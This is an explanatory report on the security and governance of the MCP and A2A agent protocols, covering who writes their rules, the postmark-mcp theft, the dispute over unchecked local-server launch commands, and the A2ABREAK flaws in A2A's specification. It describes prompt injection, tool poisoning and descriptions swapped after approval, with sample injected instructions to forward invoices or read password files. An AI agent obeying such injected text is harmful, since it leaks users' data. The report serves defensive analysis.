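# Who sets the security rules for open AI agent protocols

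## What are open agent protocols, and where can security requirements be set?

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how AI agents exchange messages with tools, users or other agents. An open protocol is one that anyone may read and build software for. The two that matter most at the end of 2026 are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

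An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can also act through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a database or a bank account. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that a model on its own can draft a letter, but an agent with an email tool can send it, often with little human oversight. An agent's tools determine what it can do, and therefore what an attacker who misleads it can do.

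Without a common protocol, every pairing of an application and a tool needs its own adapter, so ten applications and a hundred tools could need a thousand adapters. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a response to this "N × M" problem. Each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which takes 110 implementations instead of a thousand adapters. This also makes the protocol's security rules more important, because a weak rule is repeated in all 110 implementations.

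### One tool call, from start to finish

MCP divides the work among hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application in which the user runs the agent, such as a chatbot or a coding program. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. A client is a connector inside the host. The host creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, servers receive only the information they need, and the host is responsible for enforcing consent and security policy.

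Suppose a user has added an email server to a chatbot and now types a request to send Friday's meeting notes to a colleague.

1. The client contacts the server. Until July 2026 the two programs opened with a handshake and then kept a session going. The maintainers dropped both in that month's release, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, so each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's identity.
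2. The client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools. Each entry has a name such as `send_email`, a description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs the tool needs: recipient, subject, text.
3. The host gives these entries to the model along with the user's request. The model produces the name of a tool and a value for each input. It has little to go on besides what the server's author wrote about the tool.
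4. The host shows the user the proposed call and waits for a yes or a no. Many things can go wrong if the host skips this step, and the protocol lets it.
5. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the inputs, and the server does the work, here by passing the message to a mail provider.
6. The server returns a result, perhaps a line confirming delivery. The host feeds it back to the model, which may then answer the user or call another tool.

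Outside text reaches the model twice in this sequence, as a description in step 2 and as a result in step 6. Most attacks specific to agents use one of these two steps.

### "Must", "should" and "may"

The specification is the document that defines the protocol. MCP's maintainers use three words in it with fixed meanings taken from BCP 14, a document by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that breaks it does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks a free choice.

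Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has examples of MUST, SHOULD and MAY requirements. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs. Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that private data does not leak unnoticed. Clients MAY pass errors from malformed requests on to the model. A2A's specification uses the same terms.

According to the overview published with the Model Context Protocol specification, key words such as "must" carry their binding sense only in capitals. The same overview puts the consent rule in lower case: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The page on tools uses capitals, but with a weaker word: there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a call. A developer with a reason to do so can therefore build a conforming host that runs tools without asking anyone. Stein mentions one such setting, a mode in Anthropic's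 coding agent, Claude Code, that skips permission prompts.

Marking a requirement as a MUST does not guarantee that developers will follow it. The maintainers concede in the overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that a central group approves the text of protocols of this kind, but the third parties who implement it can deviate from it. They comply mostly because they want their software to work with everybody else's. This gives them a strong motive to get message formats right but a much weaker one to check inputs, since a server that skips those checks connects just as well as one that performs them.

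### Handing a task to another agent

A2A, by contrast, connects one agent to another. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might need a delivery quote from a carrier it has never dealt with. The carrier publishes an Agent Card, a small structured file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the name and skills of the carrier's agent, the address for messages and the ways to log in. The purchasing agent reads the card, authenticates and sends a message describing the parcel.

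The carrier's agent can answer at once, or it can open a task. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a task as the basic unit of work, with its own identifier and a series of states. A task to produce a quote might go from "working" to "input required", if the carrier's agent needs the parcel's weight, and then to "completed". It might also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. The quote comes back as an artifact, A2A's word for any output of a task.

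The purchasing agent never sees the carrier's model, tools or plan. Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, treats this opacity as the whole difference between the protocols: an agent uses tools through MCP and delegates work to other agents through A2A. One job often involves both, because the carrier's agent may well call MCP servers to work out its price. Huawei already uses A2A on its phones, where the assistant Celia hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

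Opacity suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. Agent Cards, like tool descriptions, are also self-descriptions. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, which help a reader confirm who issued a card. A signature can't confirm that the agent is good at what the card advertises, or honest about it.

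### How large the ecosystem is

Nobody has an exact count of MCP servers. Stein searched public code repositories and one marketplace and found 73,338 potential servers by February 2026. He then removed projects that no user had starred, entries that were documentation or unrelated code, and servers without clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

Eight months later, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) reported far higher figures in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They found 124,267 distinct servers behind 368,754 listings in 17 marketplaces, and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the servers' source code. The sevenfold rise in tools overstates the growth, because Stein relied on projects' own descriptions and left out unpopular projects. Either count is too large for any group of human reviewers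 to read every tool.

The tools agents use have also become more consequential. Stein sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and the share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure installations, not calls, so they are a rough guide to what agents do, but the direction is clear.

The large number of servers also makes it hard to choose among them. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different servers, that all send a message through Gmail. Some belonged to projects with no stars and one to a project with 1,015. The tools had last been updated between 15 and 480 days before the count. The marketplaces sort servers into broad categories and do not show that these 18 tools do the same job, so users and agents have little basis for picking the safest.

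### Three attacks

In a prompt injection, someone places text in data an agent reads, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. For example, an email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. An email tool's developer could write in its description that the model must first read the user's password file and paste it into the message.

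Change after approval is an update that makes a tool harmful once users or reviewers have accepted it. In September 2025, someone published an email server named postmark-mcp, released 15 versions that worked properly, and then added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address.

### Five places to put a rule

The postmark-mcp case is a useful example for considering where security requirements could be set. The package, hosted on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript software, impersonated the email delivery company Postmark, which confirmed it had no involvement. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the uploader published the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September, so the 15 good versions gained credibility in about two days.

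A rule in the specification applies to every developer who follows the protocol. The maintainers could write, for example, that a client MUST ask the user for approval again whenever a tool's description changes. That would help against some tool poisoning, but it would not have caught the harmful version of postmark-mcp, in which only one line of code had changed, according to the security company Koi. A specification governs the messages between client and server, and the theft took place after the message had arrived.

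Most developers build on the official software libraries instead of writing protocol code themselves, so the libraries' defaults reach people who have never read the specification. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the default should be to warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. Anyone installing postmark-mcp would have seen that warning. Unsafe defaults spread the same way. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that the official MCP libraries pass the command for starting a local server to the operating system without checking it, and every server built on those libraries inherits this behaviour. Anthropic replied that the makers of host applications are responsible for safeguards there.

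A registry is a public catalogue where anyone who meets basic conditions can publish. Its operator could require proof that the publisher of "postmark-mcp" had a right to use Postmark's name, or scan the code of each new version before releasing it. The official MCP Registry opened in preview in September 2025 with community moderation, and its operators postponed code scanning and measures against tool poisoning.

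The host's maker can go further, since the user's agent runs inside its product. It might offer only servers from a directory of tools its staff have reviewed. It might also tie each approval to one version, so the harmful update would have needed another review. A confirmation screen would have helped less, because it would have shown the right recipient and text before the server added the hidden address.

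Legislatures can set security requirements by law. They could hold host makers or registry operators responsible for the servers they distribute, or require them to warn everyone who installed a server that turns out to steal email. Governments can also encourage better security without binding companies. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the web's move to encrypted connections partly to an order that all US federal websites support them by the end of 2016. For MCP, the US has so far relied on advice. The National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, outlines gaps to close before anyone uses MCP where security is critical, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

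### Who sets standards, and how to judge them

Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by Biddle, divide the bodies that write technical standards into formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and industry-led consortia, which have no government recognition. A company can also promote a standard alone, as Anthropic did with MCP until it gave the protocol to the AAIF in December 2025.

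That scheme classes both the IETF and the AAIF as consortia, but anyone can take part in the IETF's working groups, while a few large companies hold the deciding seats at the AAIF. This difference matters a good deal for security rules, so it makes more sense to class the AAIF as vendor stewardship (control by a protocol's maker or by a foundation that a few companies run) and the IETF as a standards body, along with ISO and the ITU. Package registries and app store review are the other two places where security requirements could be set. They act on individual tools and don't change the protocol's text.

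Whoever controls a protocol can set rules for messages, such as how an agent identifies itself to a server, but does not control the agents that use it. Whether an agent should send a particular email, for example, is a question for its maker, its user and the law.

Five questions help to compare the candidates:

- Who writes the rule? Software makers know the systems best, and they also bear the cost of a strict rule.
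- Who checks it? A conformance test, which shows whether a program follows the specification, can establish that a server returns well-formed answers. Finding a hidden recipient takes somebody who reads the code or watches the server at work.
- What happens to violators? The publisher of a bad email server might lose a listing, lose access to a popular host, pay a fine, or carry on as before.
- Who can overrule or remove the deciders? Users and small developers live with the rules and may have no vote on them.
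- How fast can the rule change? Attackers needed two days with postmark-mcp. Under the policy MCP's maintainers adopted in July 2026, a feature they mark for removal keeps working for at least twelve months, which spares developers sudden breakage and also keeps any weakness in that feature alive for a year.

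## Which security problems can the protocol fix, and which fall to those who build on it?

When OX Security reported the unchecked launch commands in MCP's official libraries, it asked Anthropic to change the libraries, and Anthropic declined. The companies disagreed less about the facts than about whether preventing the harm was the job of the protocol's maintainers or of the people who build on it.

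### The dispute over local servers

A client reaches a remote MCP server over the web, but the host starts a local server as a program on the same machine. The host and the local server exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the text streams that an operating system gives every program. The host reads the command that starts the server from a configuration, usually a short file with the name of a program and some options.

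Because the libraries don't check the command, anyone who can alter the configuration can make the machine run a program of their choice, with whatever access the host has. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes four ways outsiders could do this. Some web applications let visitors fill in the configuration, and some products had safeguards that the researchers bypassed. In some coding programs, a prompt injection could lead to the same result. Nine of eleven MCP marketplaces also accepted a malicious test server.

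The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten serious flaws in individual products. They found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and put the number of vulnerable installations at "up to 200,000". OX used the 200,000 figure in its headline, but it is an upper bound rather than a count.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, describes four changes that OX proposed. Under the most far-reaching, hosts would no longer accept arbitrary commands and would launch only servers with a verified manifest, a file in which the server's author declares what the host should start. The second would block high-risk programs by default and permit only those on a list. The third would add a "dangerous mode" setting that developers would have to switch on before building a launch command from changing input. The fourth would make marketplaces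 require manifests signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

Anthropic rejected all four. It used only one word on record to describe the behaviour, "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The longer versions of its reply in the press come from OX. The reasoning, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that MCP's trust model assumes the host's configuration is trustworthy, so the host's developer has to keep outsiders away from it.

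The maintainers then updated MCP's security policy to clarify this position. In MCP's summary of the policy, they write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They add that stdio is not a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can touch). Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce that limit themselves. The maintainers still accept reports of flaws in the same code if an attacker can reach it over a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox.

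### Which side has the better argument

Anthropic is right that starting a local server means running somebody's code, and that no message format can make this safe. Other developer tools work the same way. ARMO, a security vendor that thinks OX overstated its case, points out that the notebook program Jupyter has used launch commands from configuration files since about 2015. The code editor VS Code can run a command from a project's settings as soon as someone opens the folder, whereas MCP requires approval for each server.

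The comparison holds for people who write their own configuration. It is weaker for agents, because an agent can read a stranger's email and act on it with access to its own settings, which a notebook program does not do. OX found that a prompt injection in Windsurf, a coding program, could lead to running commands without any click from the user. In the other coding programs it tested, the user had to do something first. The comparison fails for web services whose visitors can write the configuration, since those visitors do not own the machine.

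MCP already has a rule for part of this problem. The security firm Cantina notes that clients offering one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. This protects an attentive desktop user but does little for a service that starts servers unattended in a data centre.

OX mainly argues that changing the official libraries would be more efficient, because the change would reach every project built on them, whereas repairing the projects one by one is slow. OX went through more than 30 separate disclosures and listed only three of the ten product flaws as patched. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two projects that others build on, gave the same "by design" answer as Anthropic, which also passed the duty further down. If developers at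 each layer can reasonably expect those at the next to check the command, nobody may end up checking it.

OX's promise that a library change would protect everyone "instantly" is too strong. Bucknall and colleagues explain that manifest-only launching would have broken the way every existing stdio server is launched. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and each client's developer would have had to enforce the rule. Unmaintained servers would have stopped working.

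The fixes are also incomplete. A verified manifest shows who published a program and how to start it, but not whether the program is harmless. The email thief behind postmark-mcp could have written an accurate manifest, although a strict identity check might have exposed the false use of Postmark's name. Lists of permitted programs can be bypassed because some ordinary development tools can start other programs. One of OX's own ten findings was such a bypass.

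The "dangerous mode" setting looks like the best first step. Servers with a fixed command would keep working, and only developers who assemble commands from outside input would have to change anything. A library can't detect where the parts of a command came from, so a careless developer could still get this wrong, but the setting would at least warn them of the risk. The maintainers could phase in manifests afterwards, keeping the old method available during the twelve months' notice that their policy now requires. Bucknall and colleagues expect changes to become harder to coordinate as more people build servers, as happened when the web moved to encryption.

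Anthropic describes the trust boundary accurately, but that doesn't justify leaving the default unchanged. Ten products from different developers had the same kind of flaw, which suggests that many developers didn't know where the boundary was.

### Flaws in A2A's own text

A careful host developer can avoid the stdio problem alone, but other problems affect even developers who follow every rule. In *A2ABREAK* (September 2026), Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues looked for such problems in version 1.0 of the A2A specification.

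They first used Claude models to break the specification into 929 statements, and checked each against the original text. Of these, 283 described how an interaction moves from one state to another, such as a task going from "working" to "completed". The researchers combined those 283 into a finite-state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which maps every state an interaction can be in and every event that changes its state. A model then searched the machine for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat one of the specification's security goals.

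The analysis assumes that every party, including the attacker, obeys all the MUST and SHOULD rules and turns on every optional safeguard. A flaw counts only if none of these rules or safeguards prevents it, so nobody can blame it on a developer who ignored a recommendation.

Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated check rejected one, and three of the authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They removed a duplicate and four that existing rules prevented, leaving 11 confirmed flaws. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it for attacks. It produced nine in two attempts, and all nine failed the automated check.

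Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15 distinct candidates) and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. These scores imply a recall of 100%, so the researchers must have measured recall against the tool's own list of candidates, and the number of flaws the method missed is unknown.

All 11 flaws lie in the specification. The researchers found none in implementations because they did not test any, so the result can't show how many running agents are exposed. Some developers may have added protections that the specification doesn't require. The researchers describe three flaws in detail:

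- **Conversations have no owner.** A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but has no such rule for the longer conversation around the task. One client could enter another's conversation, learn from its history and influence later answers.
- **Identity gets lost in delegation.** Each agent knows only the agent that contacted it directly. If a shop's agent asks a carrier's agent, which asks a customs agent, the last one cannot tell on whose behalf it is working. The user may also receive a request for credentials without knowing which agent in the chain needs them.
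- **Nobody vouches for skills.** Even with a signed Agent Card, an agent can advertise skills it lacks in order to receive confidential data.

The other eight include tasks that can wait forever because the protocol sets no time limit, agents that wait on each other in a circle, and updates that continue after a client loses access.

The researchers also built mathematical models for the three flaws detailed above and checked them with software. Under A2A's existing protections, the software found a violation each time, and adding the proposed rule removed the violation. The researchers reported the first two flaws, which are the most severe, to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

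These flaws suggest dividing the work by whether one developer can solve the problem alone. A server's developer can assign each conversation an owner without anyone else's cooperation, although a MUST in the specification would lead more developers to do it. No single developer can fix the loss of identity, because every agent in the chain has to pass on the identity information in a form the others understand, so the specification has to define how they do this. For skills, the specification can define how a third party vouches for an agent, but some organisation still has to examine the agents.

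A full run of the analysis cost about $41 in model fees, and each finding took up to 15 minutes of a person's time. The maintainers of A2A or MCP could easily repeat it for every draft of a new version.

### What MCP leaves to its users

The NSA reached a similar conclusion about MCP's optional controls in May 2026, though no comparable study used this method on MCP's full specification. The agency calls MCP's design "flexible and underspecified". MCP did not define how to tie a session to an identity, and it gave clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connected. It left developers to decide what to record, and many record little or nothing. A server that the user has approved can often gain new capabilities without another approval. The agency concludes that security depends more on implementers' discipline than on guarantees in the protocol.

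MCP has some binding security requirements. For instance, it requires servers to validate tool inputs. Syed (2026) is therefore wrong to state, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, that it has none. Syed's division of duties is more useful. It would require server developers to check network addresses before connecting to them and restrict file tools to the folders they need. It also says that organisations that run servers should limit outgoing connections and give each server as few privileges as possible.

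The document also shows how quickly outside guidance on MCP can go out of date. Syed submitted it to the IETF in June 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone may do. One of its rules forbids servers to process tool calls before the opening handshake is complete, but MCP's maintainers removed the handshake the following month. The draft lapsed on 3 December.

Syed raises another problem that neither MCP nor A2A can solve alone. An injected instruction may reach an agent through an MCP tool, and that agent may then delegate work to a second agent over A2A. The second agent trusts the first, so it does what the attacker wants. The attack might pass from one protocol to the other even when each protocol's safeguards work properly.

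### Five protocols and six functions

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026), Kang and Diponegoro compared more protocols on a different question, whether each specification provides for membership, deliberation, voting, recording dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. They covered MCP, A2A, ACP (IBM's protocol for structured messages between agents), ANP (which routes messages through networks of agents), and ERC-8004 (a proposal for registers of agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain).

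None of the five protocols fully supports any of the six functions. All five lack voting, dissent and human escalation. Only two, MCP and ERC-8004, partly support audit. With two points for full support and one for partial support, the best score is 2 out of 12.

Those scores are of little use for judging security. Kang and Diponegoro chose their criteria to judge whether a group of agents can make decisions together, such as whether a proposed computer system complies with company rules, and agents' ability to vote on a system doesn't make it safer.

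The finding on human escalation means only that no protocol sets conditions for sending a group's decision to a person with authority over it. MCP lets a server ask the user for input in the middle of a task, but the paper excludes this feature because it serves another purpose. The paper's entry for MCP also leaves out the human approval that the specification recommends before a tool call. For an agent with access to someone's email, that approval matters more than a procedure for group decisions.

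The audit criterion applies better, because investigators need records after any attack. Kang and Diponegoro want a log that reveals tampering and allows an exact reconstruction of events. ERC-8004 comes close only because blockchains already keep such a history. They gave MCP a partial mark for its structured responses and sessions, but its maintainers have since removed sessions. Most investigations don't need an exact reconstruction, but a record of which agent called which tool, when and with what inputs would be a reasonable minimum.

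According to the paper, developers could add the missing functions to A2A as extensions, which the protocol allows, but nobody had done so. Extensions are a poor place for basic security rules, because an agent that doesn't support an extension can still take part, and a malicious agent has good reason not to support it.

### Why a message format cannot stop prompt injection

MCP gives tool descriptions and tool results their own places in a message, so an ordinary program can always tell them apart. The host then combines both with the user's request into one long text in the model's input, and the model works out its response from all of it. A language model does not separate commands from data as strictly as a database can.

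*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards consortium OASIS, lists the failure to distinguish input from instructions as a separate threat. Hosts can mark outside text as untrusted, and developers can train models to give it less weight. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, because the result still depends on how a particular model responds to particular words.

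Maintainers also cannot ban agents from following instructions found in data, since users often want them to. Someone might tell an agent to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. The colleague's email and an attacker's could both be well formed, encrypted in transit and sent from a genuine address. The difference is whether the user wants the agent to follow the instructions, and the message format has no field to record that.

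The maintainers could still add a rule that a model MUST NOT obey instructions in a tool result. But a conformance test could try only a sample of wordings, and a host that passed might fail on a wording that wasn't tested. The host might also behave differently after its maker switched models.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to phishing, in which a criminal deceives a person and uses email only to deliver the message. They see an important difference in that people's susceptibility to fraud changes little over time, while developers replace the models behind agents every few months. A new model may resist old attacks but be open to new ones, so the risk that remains after protocol-level measures is harder to predict. This turnover also means that much of the improvement may come from better models, with no change to the protocol.

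### What a protocol can still do

When an injection succeeds, a protocol can still limit what it achieves and make it easier to trace. Microsoft's Caitie McCaffrey, one of MCP's maintainers, said at a public discussion in April that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), the maintainers see MCP as one layer among several, with company gateways, registries and identity systems around it. Clare Liguori of Amazon's cloud division AWS argued that MCP is valuable to companies because it gives them a place to restrict what agents do.

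Narrow permissions probably help most. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward invoices, even if an injected message instructs it to. The NSA describes a server for the code-hosting site GitHub that received access to all of a user's projects, which meant a malicious tool could read private material and publish it in a public project. Granting permission for one project at a time would have prevented that. The protocol has to give hosts and servers a common way to express such limits, but the server's developer must offer them and the user or employer must choose them. OAuth, the existing system MCP uses to grant access, has also had flaws.

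Identity checks let a server refuse requests from unknown clients and let the owner of a resource see whom an agent is acting for. They don't stop an injection that reaches an identified agent, because the agent then misuses its own valid access. For A2A, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain, together with credentials that only the intended agent can use, so that an agent in the middle could pass a credential on but not use it.

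Signed descriptions help protect against changes made after a user approves them. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a poisoned one after its second use. The poisoned description led the agent to expose messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. A host that stored the approved description, or a signature covering it, could have detected the switch and asked for approval again. But a dishonest publisher can sign a description that is poisoned from the start. The NSA also recommends signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker cannot change or resend them.

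Logs are useful after an incident. The NSA advises recording every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, plus a digital fingerprint of the result where possible. Such a log would show that an agent forwarded invoices at three in the morning, but not the theft by postmark-mcp, which happened inside the server. The agency therefore also recommends sandboxes and filters on outgoing traffic, which the organisation running the server has to set up.

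MCP's maintainers are working on further controls of this kind. Model Context Protocol lists a proposal for labels that mark how trustworthy or sensitive data is, and a working group on interceptors, which can enforce security decisions while an agent is running. A label could show the host that an email came from outside the company, and an interceptor could then block any attempt to send data out until a person approves it. That rule would work even if the model followed the injected instructions, because ordinary software would enforce it. The rule would depend on accurate labels and on companies accepting the interruptions.

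### Where each problem can be fixed

| Problem | Best place for the fix | What would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked commands for starting local servers | Official libraries, then hosts | Safer defaults; later, verified manifests | Harmful programs with a valid manifest |
| A2A conversations without an owner | A2A specification | A binding ownership check | Servers that ignore the rule |
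| Identity lost between agents | A2A specification | A signed record of the whole chain | Misuse by a properly identified agent |
| False claims about an agent's skills | A2A specification and outside examiners | A standard way for third parties to vouch for skills | Agents that change after examination |
| Tool description changed after approval | MCP specification and hosts | Signed descriptions and fresh approval | Descriptions that were poisoned from the start |
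| Prompt injection | Models and hosts | Training, approvals and blocks on risky actions | Some attacks will succeed |
| Permissions that are too broad | Specification, servers and users | Limits for each project or action | Misuse within the limits |
| Missing records | Specification and hosts | A required minimum log of tool calls | Actions that happen inside the server |
| Server fails to check inputs | Server developers | Better code, safer libraries and testing | Servers that nobody maintains |
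| Malicious code in a server package | Registries, hosts and operators | Code scanning, review and sandboxes | Well-hidden code |
| Attacks that pass from MCP to A2A | Both specifications, hosts and operators | Shared identity records and limits on delegation | Agents that trust each other too readily |

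## Who decides what goes into MCP and A2A today?

Several of the fixes discussed so far need new text in a specification. For example, A2A has to give each conversation an owner, and MCP would have to require fresh approval when a tool's description changes. Eight people vote on changes to MCP, and two of them, both Anthropic employees, can veto any decision. A committee of eight companies decides on changes to A2A. The AAIF hosts both protocols but doesn't write either specification.

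### From Anthropic to a foundation

Anthropic's Mike Krieger has described the early MCP as "an internal project to solve a problem our own teams were facing". For eight months after MCP's release in November 2024, the project made decisions informally. Then David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two inventors, wrote its first formal rules in *Model Context Protocol Governance* (2025). He explained that outsiders could not see how the team made decisions, had no defined way to influence those decisions, and had nowhere to take a dispute.

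Soria Parra's solution was a hierarchy modelled on open-source projects such as the programming languages Python and Rust. He put himself and his co-inventor, Justin Spahr-Summers, at the top as lead maintainers with a veto over everything. He wrote that the project already worked this way in practice, so the rules made the inventors' control easier to see without reducing it.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Krieger said in the foundation's announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) that the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven".

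Four days earlier, Soria Parra had opened a proposal on how MCP's own rules could change. He was both its author and sponsor. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025) allows only lead maintainers to propose amendments and gives the public at least five days to comment. He considered letting any maintainer propose amendments, but thought this could destabilize the project. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive and elections for new leads as slow and disruptive.

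The donation legally placed MCP within LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that must approve any amendment to the project's governance. It did not change the project's hierarchy. Spahr-Summers has since stepped down, and in April 2026 Soria Parra announced that Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, would join him as lead maintainer.

### What each rank can do

Anyone who reports a problem or joins a discussion is a contributor. After two or three months of steady work, a contributor with suitable sponsors can become a member and, six months later, a maintainer. Each maintainer runs one part of the project, such as a software library, and can approve changes to it.

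Core maintainers vote on the specification, appoint maintainers and can overturn maintainers' decisions by majority. Besides the leads, there are six core maintainers, including Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, Clare Liguori of AWS and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. New core maintainers join by invitation.

MCP's two lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers, can veto any decision, and can act alone where core maintainers would need several approvals. They serve for life, and the rules contain no way to remove them. Under those rules, they should step in only on contested governance questions or when the core maintainers can't reach a decision, and they have to explain their reasoning in public.

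An amendment to these rules needs approval from two-thirds of all core maintainers. Model Context Protocol's governance page counts the two leads as core maintainers, which makes eight voters and a threshold of six. The leads therefore need four colleagues to agree, but they can dismiss any of those colleagues, which weakens this check. Even if the six other core maintainers all agreed, they could not put a rule for removing a lead to the vote.

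### A proposal from draft to vote

Suppose a security researcher wants MCP to require fresh approval whenever a tool's description changes. When the proposal system began in July 2025, anyone could start by filing an issue on GitHub. The procedure in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* now demands more preparation:

1. The researcher takes the idea to the working group that covers the area. The group first tries to decide by "lazy consensus", in which somebody announces a proposal with a deadline and it passes if nobody objects.
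2. If the group agrees to sponsor the idea, the researcher submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). It must explain the security implications, even if there are none, and come with a working prototype.
3. The group's representative, called the sponsor, marks the proposal as a draft, and people comment on it in public.
4. The sponsor puts it on the agenda of the core maintainers' fortnightly meeting. They consider the prototype, the benefit, the level of support, and the fit with MCP's roadmap and design principles. They can accept it, reject it or return it with comments.
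5. After acceptance, the author writes the new specification text and completes a reference implementation, a program that shows the feature working. If the change affects how programs visibly behave, somebody also writes a conformance test. The sponsor then marks the proposal as final.

An outsider's main obstacle is getting a working group to sponsor the proposal in step 1. If no group does so within 180 days, the core maintainers close the proposal as dormant without a vote. The core maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves, but under the guidelines this is an exception, usually for their own ideas.

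Insiders can start a proposal more easily. At a meeting on 1 April 2026, the core maintainers agreed that MCP needed a policy for retiring old features. Sixteen days later, Delimarsky opened *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (2026), listing himself as both author and sponsor. The proposal became the policy that guarantees twelve months' notice.

The roadmap also matters because proposals outside its priorities wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. In the March 2026 roadmap, the maintainers listed "deeper security and authorization work" among the topics they would support but not actively drive, with proposals reviewed "as time permits". Two such proposals were already waiting. One would tie an access token to the program that received it, so that a thief could not use it elsewhere. The other would improve how programs prove their identity. Neither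 is listed as adopted in Model Context Protocol's own index, which runs to October 2026.

That roadmap covered only one cycle, and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) replaced it in August. Still, a security rule can stall in this system for months without anyone voting against it.

### A2A's eight companies

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding members. In August 2025 IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. A year later the project moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the AAIF.

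A Technical Steering Committee of eight members decides what goes into A2A. Under the March 2026 version of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, Google, IBM and the six founding partners each appoint one employee to the committee and can replace that person at any time. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A meeting needs half the members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present, so three companies could approve a change at a meeting of four. Electronic votes need five members in favor.

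This arrangement appears not to have changed with the move to the AAIF. Forkast reports that A2A and MCP remain separate projects with their own technical steering committees. The eight companies would therefore decide whether to accept the two changes that Lotfi and colleagues are working on with A2A's maintainers.

Anyone may propose an extension to A2A, and the committee's meetings are meant to be open to the public, but nobody outside the eight companies has a vote. This is a "startup phase" under the rules, which require the committee to choose a permanent composition that takes effect 18 months after the project began. Counting from June 2025, that is late December 2026, although the committee can pick another date. Elections are one option under the rules, but the current members make the choice.

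A2A has a stronger claim to vendor neutrality than MCP because Google, which invented A2A, can be outvoted, while the two Anthropic employees who lead MCP cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI have no seat on A2A's committee, and five of the companies that do (Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow) are not top-tier members of the AAIF.

### What the AAIF controls

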